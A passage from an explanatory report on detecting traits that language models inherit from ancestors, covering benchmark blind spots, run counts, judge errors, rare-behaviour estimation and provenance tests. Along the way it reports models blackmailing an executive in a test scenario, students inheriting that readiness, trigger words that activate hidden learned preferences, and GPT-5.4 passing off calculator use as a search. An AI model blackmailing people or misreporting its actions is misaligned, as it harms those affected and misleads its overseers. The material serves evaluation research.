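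The Kimi model that CEIAS describes, K2.5, is the base of Cursor's Composer 2, so Composer 2 probably had a political slant to inherit. NIST's test of an earlier Kimi model left this unclear.

### Many models can earn the same score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples like the training data that the developer set aside for testing. Incidental details of training then determine which of these models the developer gets.

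A toy model with two weights, x and y, shows how a model can keep an inherited trait and still pass a benchmark. Suppose that training and testing both check only whether x + y = 10. If training reduces the squared error (x + y − 10)² by small steps of gradient descent, each step changes x and y by the same amount, so x − y never changes. A model that starts at (0, 0) ends at (5, 5), and one that starts at (8, 0) ends at (9, 1). Both get full marks, even though the second model keeps the difference of 8 between its starting weights, because the test depends only on their sum.

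Real training is much messier than the toy model, and it can disturb habits it doesn't target. Still, the toy model shows why a developer should not expect training on one task to erase everything else in the base model, or assume from a good score on that task that it did.

D'Amour and colleagues tested their claim by training models that were identical except for arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that can determine the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They then ran stress tests, which compare a model's performance across subgroups, on altered inputs, or on matched versions of one example. Models with equivalent scores on held-out data behaved differently on these tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of clinical risk from health records. These differences suggest that the training data alone did not cause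 the failures, since the models being compared were trained on the same data.

Later work found similar differences between language models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) summarizes studies in which models that differ only in their random seed reach nearly equal accuracy but disagree on individual answers.

Other results suggest that the differences between seeds are limited. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports 45 new training runs on small language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes. Training mostly followed the same course whatever the seed, apart from a few outlier runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares models' predictions word by word. Larger models grew more alike again late in training, while smaller ones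 never did. Models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, so two models that agree on everyday text could still differ on an obscure subject.

These seed experiments also show why inheritance is hard to prove. The models in them have the same ancestry but still differ by chance. If a suspected descendant behaves differently from one control model, chance might explain the difference, so a tester would need several controls to measure how much variation to expect.

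### Conditions that do not bring the trait out

A benchmark may include the right question and still miss the trait because it tests the model under the wrong conditions. Nief and colleagues demonstrated this with student models that had learned from number lists written by an animal-loving teacher model. They trained the students with Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. They then asked the students about their favourite animals under that prompt, an empty prompt, and a prompt identifying the model as ChatGPT.

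A student of the teacher that preferred wolves, trained at LoRA rank 32, named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers under the training prompt but in only 12.9 per cent under the empty one. The untrained model's rate was 8.9 per cent, but the difference of about four points probably shouldn't be taken as the part of the trait that survived the change of prompt. Nief and colleagues give one baseline for each animal without saying which prompt produced it, and the prompt itself affects how often a model mentions wolves.

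The table below gives results for four animals, each at the rank where students trained under the Qwen prompt showed the strongest effect. The last column is a rough check on the empty prompt, using students that learned from the same teacher under the ChatGPT prompt, so the test included neither their training prompt nor Qwen's.

| Animal (LoRA rank) | Untrained model | Qwen-trained, Qwen prompt | Qwen-trained, ChatGPT prompt | Qwen-trained, empty prompt | ChatGPT-trained, empty prompt |
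|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf (32) | 8.9 | 50.4 | 19.9 | 12.9 | 13.0 |
| Eagle (128) | 4.7 | 71.9 | 11.7 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| Owl (64) | 1.3 | 21.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cat (8) | 9.5 | 39.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

*Percentage of answers naming the animal, from Nief and colleagues.*

The last two columns nearly match for every animal. The simplest explanation is that this model names wolves about 13 per cent of the time under an empty prompt, and that almost none of the acquired preference showed. The cat results show even more clearly how a single baseline can mislead. The student named cats in 2.6 per cent of answers under the empty prompt, which looks like an aversion to cats when compared with the untrained rate of 9.5 per cent, but it named them in 39 per cent of answers under its training prompt. A conclusive check would measure the untrained model under each prompt separately.

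The most extreme case was a rank-8 student that learned about wolves under the ChatGPT prompt. It named wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers under that prompt and in 0.9 per cent under Qwen's. A tester using only the Qwen prompt would have found no sign of the preference.

Nief and colleagues traced the effect to particular words by switching LoRA's added weights, which are separate from the original ones, on or off at each word of the input. Students of the cat and eagle teachers kept most of the preference when the added weights were active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and lost almost all of it when the weights were active everywhere except at that word. The name seems to trigger what the student learned. It can also do this from the user's message. When the researchers moved Qwen's default prompt there, the wolf student still named wolves in 30.6 per cent of answers.

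Egan and colleagues found a related problem with student models trained on a teacher's step-by-step answers to mathematics and common-sense questions. The students showed little of their teacher's preference on the usual test, which asks for a favourite animal in one word. The preference became stronger when the researchers added an instruction to reason before answering. They attribute this to the context that training and the test then shared, in line with Nief and colleagues' results.

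It is uncertain how far this applies outside subliminal learning. A preference learned from number lists under one fixed prompt may depend unusually heavily on that prompt. R1's political censorship, by comparison, appears in response to ordinary questions when people run the model on their own computers. But most users of a commercial product use the model with a system prompt that the company wrote, so a benchmark run without that prompt tests the model in a setting those users never see.

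A benchmark result for one form of a model may also not hold for another. Companies often quantise a model to save memory, rounding its weights to a smaller set of values. Perplexity had tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776, its "decensored" descendant of R1, on its own fixed benchmark and found it free of political censorship. But in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found ten groups of topics that an 8-bit quantised copy refused to discuss, although the full-precision model did not refuse. When they told the models to explain Tiananmen Square 1989, the full-precision version described the protests and the crackdown, while the quantised version skipped its reasoning and declined, as R1 does.

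The problem reached users because Perplexity's developers had evaluated the unquantised version, while its public service used the quantised one, as a Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. One plausible explanation is that the retraining had suppressed R1's refusals through small changes to the weights, and rounding erased some of those changes. If so, the trait was still present but inactive in the version that passed the benchmark.

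Rager and colleagues also complicate the earlier finding that R1's distilled students are almost free of censorship. They tested the 70-billion-parameter student built on Llama and found that it refused requests on many subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Naseh and colleagues had counted censored replies from the same student on only 0.15 per cent of their prompts. They used a fixed collection of prompts, largely from Reddit and Twitter, whereas Rager and colleagues got the model to list topics it might refuse and then tested those. The two teams may also have run the model under different settings. The 0.15 per cent rate describes one set of prompts under one set of conditions, so it would be unsafe to treat it as a general property of the student.

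### The language of the test

An English benchmark can miss a trait that is obvious in another language. In NIST's test of Kimi K2 Thinking, agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points was about 26 per cent in Chinese but 7 per cent in English, and NIST described the censorship in Spanish and Arabic as minimal. CEIAS found a similar gap across its ten most affected topics, where 24 per cent of answers in English and 59 per cent in Mandarin contained significant party framing.

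The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. The independent replication of the Gemini experiments included a side test of several models on its censorship questions in both English and simplified Chinese. MiniMax M3, a Chinese model that was surprisingly honest in English, was far more censored in Chinese. Almost no other model in the test showed such a large difference.

R1 shows no comparable gap between Chinese and English. When Naseh and colleagues translated their English prompts, R1 censored 99.6 per cent of them in Chinese, 81.3 per cent in Korean and 61.2 per cent in Farsi. The English rate is 100 per cent by construction, so only the other three languages can be compared fairly. A test in Farsi would have missed more than a third of the censorship seen in Chinese.

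However, a difference between a model's answers in Chinese and in English is weak evidence of Chinese ancestry. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American models, also gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. One likely cause is Chinese-language training text, much of which has been censored. To attribute a model's slant in Chinese to a particular ancestor, a tester would have to show that it exceeds the slant of unrelated models in Chinese.

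### A model that is too weak to misbehave

Some tests reveal a bad disposition only if the model is skilled enough to act on it. To blackmail the executive in the earlier scenario, a model has to infer that the affair gives it leverage and then write a threatening message. A model that fails partway through will get a perfect safety score even if it has the disposition.

This happened in the replication's attempt to pass blackmail from Gemma to a Llama model with three billion parameters. The available software could not give this student a working email tool, so the student had to write its emails as plain text. On the first attempt it continued the inbox, writing up to 80 emails in the names of various characters and never sending one as itself. The judge model flagged one reply as blackmail, but in that reply the student was writing as the executive and threatening his mistress. On the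 second attempt the student was given a strict format and told to send at most one email, and 28 of 60 replies broke down into gibberish or stray formatting codes. When the scenario gave the student a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, only one run in 30 counted as blackmail. The low rate shows that the student could not handle the scenario, and is almost no evidence of what a more capable student would have done.

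The Google DeepMind team suspected the same of Olmo, the model without the trait in the team's experiments. After Olmo's normal fine-tuning, its reasoning almost never mentioned that blackmail was possible, so the team thinks a lack of ability probably explains why Olmo didn't blackmail anyone.

Separating the two steps makes the ambiguity clear. If a model can only blackmail after noticing the opportunity, then

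P(blackmail) = P(notices) × P(blackmail, given that it notices)

Suppose one model notices the opportunity for blackmail in 2 per cent of runs and takes it in half of those, while another always notices it but takes it in only 1 per cent of runs. Both score 1 per cent for blackmail, but the second has a real tendency to refrain, while the first could become dangerous if its developer made it better at reading email. Reporting how often the model noticed the opportunity, as the Google DeepMind team did, helps to distinguish them, though a model can notice something without writing it down.

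Lack of skill does not explain every low score. The replication's Qwen student almost never blackmailed and its Nemotron student often did, although both engaged with the scenario and used the email tool unreliably. In one run, the Qwen student found the emails about the affair, labelled them "Personal - Ignore" and sent a warning about business strategy instead. That looks more like a failure to pick up the trait than a lack of skill, although one run is weak evidence.

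### A score that hides the pattern

Even when a benchmark brings out the trait, the final score can hide it. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two copies of a model, fine-tuned with different seeds, that are each 60 per cent accurate but give the same prediction on only 20 per cent of the questions.

Suppose a test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 40 of them about modern Chinese history. Model A has no political slant. Model B has inherited a slant that makes it choose the Chinese government's version of events, but it is slightly better than Model A at everything else. The two models could get the same total score, which would hide the slant.

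| | History questions right (of 40) | Other questions right (of 960) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 32 | 768 | 80% |
| Model B | 4 | 796 | 80% |

Model B gets 10 per cent of the history questions right and model A gets 80 per cent, but their totals are equal. Because of the slant, B gets 28 fewer history questions right than A, but it makes up all 28 through a small advantage on the other questions. In general, if a trait affects a fraction f of the questions and lowers accuracy on them by d percentage points, the total falls by f × d points. Here that is 0.04 × 70, or 2.8 points. If the test had only four history questions, the same slant would lower the total by about 0.3 points, which few people would notice.

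Reporting scores by subject would expose model B, but not every biased model. Suppose model C, like model A, gets 32 history questions right, but all eight of its wrong answers match the government's version, while model A's are spread across the other options. Accuracy treats every wrong answer alike, so A and C get the same history score and the same total. Only their answers to individual questions distinguish them (a later section considers whether such answers can also reveal a model's ancestry).

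The scoring rule can discard evidence even earlier. Nief and colleagues counted an answer only if it contained the target animal's name. But students of the wolf-loving teacher often answered "wolverine", which does not contain "wolf", and students of a dragonfly-loving teacher often chose bees. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how to score these near misses. A strict rule will undercount a trait that changed slightly between teacher and student, while a looser one risks counting unrelated answers.

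### What a safety benchmark does catch

Safety benchmarks are good at finding an inherited trait when it is overt and their questions happen to elicit it. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary set of harmful requests exposed the problem that student models had inherited from a malicious teacher model, and the testers did not need to know where it came from. Similarly, anyone who runs the blackmail scenario on Gemma would easily notice its readiness to blackmail.

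Safety benchmarks often cover subjects on which developers already agree. Rager and colleagues found that Llama, Claude Haiku and descendants of R1 all refused requests involving human trafficking, weapons, self-harm and harassment. The models differed much more on politics, where Llama and Claude Haiku answered questions about Taiwan, protests and censorship that the Llama-based student of R1 refused. A benchmark of harmful requests would therefore give these models similar scores and miss the subjects on which their lineages differ most.

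Adding harmless political questions would help only if the scoring rule counted a refusal as a failure. The harmless tasks in K2-Horizon's agent tests serve a similar purpose, and the same idea could apply to questions about history. Even then, the judge would need to recognise fluent but false answers, such as R1's stock statements.

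## How many test runs does it take to find or rule out a trait?

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can bring out a trait in one run and not in the next. Even a test with the right questions, conditions and scoring rule can therefore miss a trait by chance. The likelihood of missing it depends on how often the trait appears and how many runs the tester does.

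### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model shows a trait in a fraction p of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees n clean runs can rule out any rate that would have made such a result very unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5 per cent, the highest rate still standing is the one that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

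If a trait doesn't appear in n test runs, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This shortcut is known as the rule of three. After 64 clean runs the trait's rate could still be as high as 4.6 per cent, and after 704 clean runs about 0.4 per cent. At a rate of 0.4 per cent, the trait would appear about 4,000 times in a million conversations.

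By the same equation, a tester who wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing a trait at least once needs 59 runs if the trait appears in 5 per cent of runs, 299 if it appears in 1 per cent, and 2,995 if it appears in 0.1 per cent.

### A clean result without a working control

The independent replication of the Gemini experiments left out date confusion after a search found no teacher model that showed it. The search covered eight models from Google's Gemma and Gemini 2.5 families. These models treat 2023 or 2024 as the current year, and documents dated later than that trigger the trait. Each model summarised 64 documents dated 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the reasoning and answers for any doubt about the date and flagged none.

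The replication then used three newer models as positive controls, which are models expected to have the trait, to check whether the test could detect it. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also each scored 0 out of 64. The replication therefore does not show whether the eight candidates lack the trait or the test is too weak to find it.

The controls may not have been true positives either. Google DeepMind had found date confusion in Gemini 3.1 Pro and in a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been fine-tuned, but the replication tested neither. The released Gemini 3 Flash may have lost the trait in later training. The replication left out the Pro models because its researchers did not trust Google's summaries of those models' reasoning.

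The clean results would have been much more useful if a control had shown the trait. If a control's output had cast doubt on the date in 16 of 64 runs, a candidate with 0 out of 64 would probably have had the trait at less than a fifth of the control's rate.

The replication's reported total of 704 runs matches eleven models (eight candidates and three controls) at 64 runs each. The 0.4 per cent bound limits only the average rate across the eleven. If ten of them never doubted the date, the eleventh could still do so in about 4.6 per cent of runs, the same upper bound as from its own 64 runs alone.

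### Telling a student from its base model

A base model may show some of the trait before any training, so evidence of inheritance usually means comparing two rates. Suppose the true rates are p₁ and p₂, and the tester wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. The number of runs each model needs is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

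where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², the squared sum of the standard values for that significance level and that chance of detection.

For rates of 5 and 26 per cent, close to those for blackmail before and after Nemotron learned from Gemma, the formula gives 43 runs per model. A common variant that pools the two rates gives 46, so about 45 is a fair target. For rates of 1 and 2 per cent, both versions give about 2,300 runs per model, and for 0.1 and 0.2 per cent they give about 23,500. A few dozen runs are enough to detect a trait that a student has picked up strongly, but detecting a faint one can easily cost more than training the student.

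### Many runs of a single student

These calculations assume that runs are independent, which is reasonable for a question about one particular student. It is less reasonable for a claim about a training method, because another student trained the same way with a different random seed might have a different rate. Even a thousand runs of one student provide very little evidence about another student's rate.

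Suppose a tester trains m students with different seeds and runs each k times. The variance of their average rate is about

σ²/m + p(1 − p)/(mk)

where σ² is the variance in the true rate from one student to another. Extra runs shrink only the second term. With a single student the first term stays at σ² however many runs there are, and the tester has no way to estimate it.

The replication trained three Nemotron students on Gemma's answers and ran each one 150 times. Their blackmail rates ranged from 21 to 31 per cent. Treating the 450 runs as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of about 22 to 30 per cent for the average. Treating each student as one observation gives roughly 13 to 38 per cent, because three observations give only a rough estimate of an average. The wider interval is probably wider than it needs to be, since the three rates differ only slightly more than we would expect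 by chance. Both intervals are well above the untrained model's 4.7 per cent, so both support the finding that blackmail transferred.

A tester can pool results across seeds with a cluster bootstrap. The tester draws whole students at random, with replacement, recomputes the average, repeats this thousands of times and reports the spread of the averages. The replication did this for negative emotion, with five seeds in most conditions. Those seeds changed the order of the training examples but not the starting values of the LoRA weights, so the spread could have been too narrow. A further check that varied both gave broadly similar results.

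### More prompts or more repeats

Runs of the same prompt also tend to resemble each other. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every question and estimated how often a model would get a whole family right in 16 runs, four per variant.

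The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 per cent when all 16 runs had to be right. A small rate of error grows quickly under this rule. If a model gets a question right in five of its six runs, its single-try score on that question is 83 per cent, but only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of those runs contain no mistake, or 33 per cent. (These rates describe unusually treacherous questions, since Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had got wrong.)

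Yet the models did much better than they would have if their errors had been independent. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 per cent on single tries. At that rate, sixteen independent tries would all succeed about 70 per cent of the time, but Astra's all succeeded 92.4 per cent of the time because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

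An inherited trait could appear only on certain prompts. Suppose it appears every time on 1 prompt in 100 and never on the rest. A tester who picks one prompt and runs it 704 times has a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing, while a tester who runs 704 different prompts once each will almost certainly find the trait. The rule of three holds for prompts of the kind the tester sampled, so a fixed number of runs is usually better spent on new prompts than on repeats. Repeats are useful once a prompt has produced the trait, to check whether it does so reliably.

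### When the judge makes mistakes

When a trait is rare, a judge model that wrongly flags even a small share of replies can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose the trait appears in 0.1 per cent of replies, and the judge catches every case but also flags 1 per cent of replies without the trait. In 10,000 runs it will flag about 110 replies, of which only about 10 show the trait.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If the judge catches a share s of true cases and wrongly flags a share f of innocent replies, it will flag a fraction q = sp + f(1 − p) of all replies, so

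p = (q − f)/(s − f)

In practice the correction does not help much with rare traits, because the tester has to know f very precisely. In the example, the judge would flag 1.1 per cent of the student's replies and 1.0 per cent of replies from a base model without the trait. Telling these rates apart would take about 166,000 runs of each model. Having people, or a more careful second judge, reread the 110 flagged replies is far less work.

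Kelly and colleagues ran such a check by having Claude Fable 5.2 re-examine the answers their judge had marked wrong. It rated about 3 per cent of them as possibly correct. That is only 0.3 per cent of all the answers, which is very good for a benchmark, but the same error rate would produce three false alarms for every real case of a trait that appears in 0.1 per cent of runs. Even one false alarm can mislead when there are few runs, as with the single response from the small Llama student that was wrongly flagged as a blackmail attempt.

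A clean result is weaker evidence if the judge misses true cases. If it catches only half of them, 64 clean runs rule out rates above 9.1 per cent instead of above 4.6 per cent. A positive control helps here too, because running the judge on replies that a person has confirmed as examples of the trait shows what share it catches.

### Testing for many traits at once

A developer who doesn't know what a model might have inherited will want to test for many traits. At the 5 per cent significance level, each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. With 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

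The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of traits. For 20 traits it becomes 0.25 per cent, which raises the number of runs needed by a factor of about 1.9. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent then takes about 4,400 runs per model instead of 2,300. Clean results become weaker by a similar amount. To be 95 per cent confident in all 20 bounds at once, the tester must replace 3/n with about 6/n, so 64 clean runs rule out only rates above 8.9 per cent. This is a modest increase in runs for testing 20 traits, especially if the same runs can test several of them.

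The correction should count every trait the tester looked at, including any they thought of only after reading the replies. A tester who notices something odd in the replies can instead treat it as a new hypothesis and test it on fresh runs. Testers can also combine traits into a few questions in advance. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but registered only three hypotheses before looking at the results.

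### Reading probabilities instead of sampling

Reading a model's token probabilities is a more efficient way to measure how often it gives a short answer than sampling. Before a model writes each token, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. If "owl" is a single token, its probability after a question about favourite animals is the rate that thousands of sampled answers would approximate. If the word is two tokens, the tester multiplies the probability of the first by the probability of the second given the first.

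Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, used this method on students trained on an owl-loving teacher's answers or number lists. When sampled, the students trained on number lists named owls only 0 to 2 per cent of the time, which looks like no transfer. Amram then computed exact probabilities over 210 prompts, made up of ten wordings of the question, each asked once on its own and 20 times after a random list of numbers. The owl students were 1.3 to 2.5 times as likely to answer "owl" as matched control students.

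This would have been hard to show by sampling. If the control's rate were 1 per cent, detecting a 1.3-fold increase would take about 20,000 runs of each student, and detecting a 2.5-fold increase would take about 1,200.

The extra precision also showed that the students had shifted towards several animals, not just owls. "Dog" became 1.33 times as likely and "eagle" 3.05 times. A tester who had measured only owls would have reported a small but statistically significant inheritance of the teacher's trait.

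Exact probabilities remove sampling noise but not other sources of uncertainty. Amram based the significance test on the ten wordings, not on all 210 prompts, which makes sense because prompts that share a wording are not independent. Each student also came from a single training seed, so differences between seeds could account for some of the shift. The method also requires access to token probabilities, which some providers do not offer, and an answer short enough to specify in advance. Adding up the probabilities of every possible blackmail email, for example, is not feasible.

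### Traits too rare to sample directly

Some behaviours are so rare that a normal test has almost no chance of showing them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply to each request, 1.6 per cent of the replies were harmful. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 per cent but reached only 64 per cent, so two models that look equally safe on one try can differ when users ask many times.

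Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They add a steering vector to the model to make harmful replies common, sample from this altered version, and weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

estimated rate = average of h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge labels reply x harmful and 0 otherwise, and P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of that reply under the original and the altered model. A harmful reply that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write as the original counts as a thousandth of a case. With 500 samples, the method can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. It requires the model's weights and a good idea of how the trait shows up in replies, since a steering vector for a different behaviour would make the wrong replies common.

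They also found that paraphrasing a prompt could change the rate enormously. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19 per cent for the most dangerous of 25 paraphrases. A very precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to the model's behaviour on another.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this variation between prompts to predict what a larger test would find. They measure each prompt's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, even when it is far too small for the behaviour to appear in a sample, and then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the threshold such that only one prompt in n has a higher probability. They find that −log Q(n) tends to fall as a power of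 n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same fraction.

For example, suppose the one-in-100 prompt has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 prompt 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again at each step, it will be about 2.7 for the one-in-10,000 prompt and 1.8 for the one-in-100,000 prompt, giving probabilities of about 0.2 and 1.7 per cent. A test on 1,000 prompts would probably not have shown the behaviour, but on this forecast a large deployment will include prompts that trigger it fairly often.

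Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer but not to certify a model as safe. The forecasts also use only the ten highest values in each test and depend on later prompts coming from the same source as the tested ones.

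Jones and colleagues can also make their forecasts from a model's replies alone, but only by sampling each prompt many times. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also works from replies but needs far fewer runs, provided that the behaviour comes in degrees. The method finds the prompts that produce the most extreme tenth of replies, for example, then searches near those for the most extreme tenth again. Three such steps reach a behaviour with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. With as few as 200 runs, the team estimated how often models write far too much. The method might suit negative emotion, which judges already score from 0 to 10, better than blackmail, which a model either commits or doesn't. The prompts are artificial strings of tokens, so the probabilities help to compare models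 but don't predict what users will see.

A developer with a large record of real conversations can run more tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes having a new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, then counting the misbehaviour to forecast how often it will occur after release. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, ruling out a behaviour at that rate would take about 600,000 runs in which it never appeared.

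The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would misuse its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues think most of this 21-fold error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which more runs of the same simulation would not have corrected.

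## Can the answers to an ordinary benchmark reveal a model's ancestry?

Testing a model for inherited traits takes many runs, and the tester first has to decide which traits to look for. Knowing the model's ancestors would shorten the list. Developers don't always name these ancestors, but a model's answers, including those to standard benchmark questions, can reveal them. Average scores are a poor guide to ancestry, as the comparison of Composer 2 with other coding models showed. A better method is to compare two models' answers to each question and check whether they agree more often than unrelated models' answers would.

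### Matching next words on random prompts

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe an early provenance test that needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to query the models. Suppose a tester suspects that a model g descends from a candidate parent f, for instance through fine-tuning. The tester draws T short random prompts, avoiding ones like "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue in the same way. Each model supplies its most likely next token for each prompt, and the similarity of the two models is the share of prompts on which they match:

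μ = (prompts on which f and g give the same next token) / T

Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so no fixed value of μ proves descent. The tester therefore also measures the suspect's similarity to several control models, which should resemble the candidate parent in purpose and ability but not be ancestors of the suspect. The result is positive only if the suspect matches the candidate parent significantly more often than it matches any control.

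If the suspect matches the candidate parent on 55 per cent of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 50 per cent, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.525 × 0.475 / 1,000), or about 2.2 percentage points. The 5-point gap is therefore 2.2 standard errors, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 1.3 per cent of the time. With 3,000 prompts, the same gap would be 3.9 standard errors and would arise by chance about once in 20,000 tries.

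The tester makes this comparison with every control and corrects for the number of comparisons using the Holm–Bonferroni method. With m controls, the smallest p-value (the probability of such a gap arising by chance) must be below 0.05/m, the next smallest below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to the largest, which must be below 0.05. If there are several candidate parents, the tester picks the model that best matches the suspect and compares it with all the others. If that model is a control, the result is negative.

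Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections of small public models, more than 600 in total, with up to four billion parameters (weights) each. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 per cent of the positive results were correct (the precision), and the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the true descendants (the recall). The true parent was the most similar model in 93 per cent of cases in one collection and 89 per cent in the other, so no test that picks the most similar model could have done much better.

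Precision fell as the number of prompts rose, because more prompts make smaller similarities statistically significant, and some of those similarities have causes other than descent. The significance level limits errors from the random choice of prompts, but it does not correct for a poor choice of controls. When the researchers used only four randomly chosen controls, precision dropped to 55 per cent in one collection and below 10 per cent in the other, which included specialised models for medicine and coding. Two unrelated coding models can easily look like parent and child if all the controls are general-purpose models.

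Shared training data can cause the same mistake. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, give an example from Pythia, a family of open research models. Two Pythia models were trained separately, one on a large collection of text and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. They gave the same next token 79.8 per cent of the time. A real fine-tune of the first model matched it only 77.1 per cent of the time, and the closest control matched it 64.5 per cent of the time. The test would have classified the two separately trained models as related, with a p-value of about one in 100,000. The prompts came from the training text itself, which may have exaggerated the similarity. Adding a control trained on the same data would guard against this mistake, but Nikolić and colleagues warn that such controls can raise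 the threshold so much that real descendants fail the test.

Choosing better prompts helped more than adding prompts. Nikolić and colleagues generated prompts in groups of 64 and kept the one from each group on which the candidate parents and controls disagreed most. This selection reduced agreement between the two most similar pretrained models from 64 to 16 per cent, and 500 chosen prompts worked about as well as 3,000 random ones.

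### Wrong answers as fingerprints

A newer test, described in *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), takes its prompts from MMLU, a standard knowledge benchmark whose questions each have four possible answers. The name *Stemma* comes from manuscript studies, where scholars use the variants that copies share to work out which copy descends from which.

Correct answers are weak evidence of descent because good models agree on them anyway. Suppose two unrelated models each get 70 per cent of a set of four-option questions right, make their mistakes independently, and spread those mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. They will agree on 0.7² + 0.3²/3, or 52 per cent, of the questions, and nearly all of that agreement comes from correct answers. When both are wrong, they pick the same wrong option only a third of the time. Shared mistakes are therefore much better evidence, especially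 if few other models make them.

Stemma looks for mistakes that are characteristic of the source model, the suspected ancestor. It tests the source four times on each of 3,000 random MMLU questions, rotating the options so that each appears once under each letter. A question is kept only if the source chooses the same wrong option in at least three of the four rotations, which rules out answers caused by a bias toward a particular letter. The source must also give that option a higher probability than the alternatives on average. Finally, an unrelated model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, must choose the same wrong option in fewer than half of the rotations. This removes questions that many models get wrong in the same way or that have a mistake in the answer key.

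Stemma then ranks the remaining questions and keeps the best 40. It favours questions where the source gives its wrong answer a much higher probability than any other option, since a little retraining is less likely to change such answers. It also favours questions where Phi rarely gives the same answer as the source. The tester asks the suspect these 40 questions in all four rotations and counts how many of the 160 answers match the source's. Choosing the questions requires the source's token probabilities, but the tester needs only text from the suspect.

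Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect with Qwen2.5-7B as the source. The related model is its instruction-tuned version, which Alibaba trained further to follow requests, and the unrelated model is Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model from a later generation. On 40 random questions, the related model gave the same answer as the source on 32 and the unrelated model on 21. On 40 selected questions, the related model matched the source on 39 and the unrelated model on 10, the average expected from guessing among four options.

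The full evaluation covered 56 public models in seven groups. Each group had a base model, its instruction-tuned version and six other variants, such as fine-tunes, quantised copies and merges (which combine the weights of several models). Zhang and colleagues used the base and instruction-tuned models as sources and compared each with every other model. This gave 770 pairs, 98 of them related.

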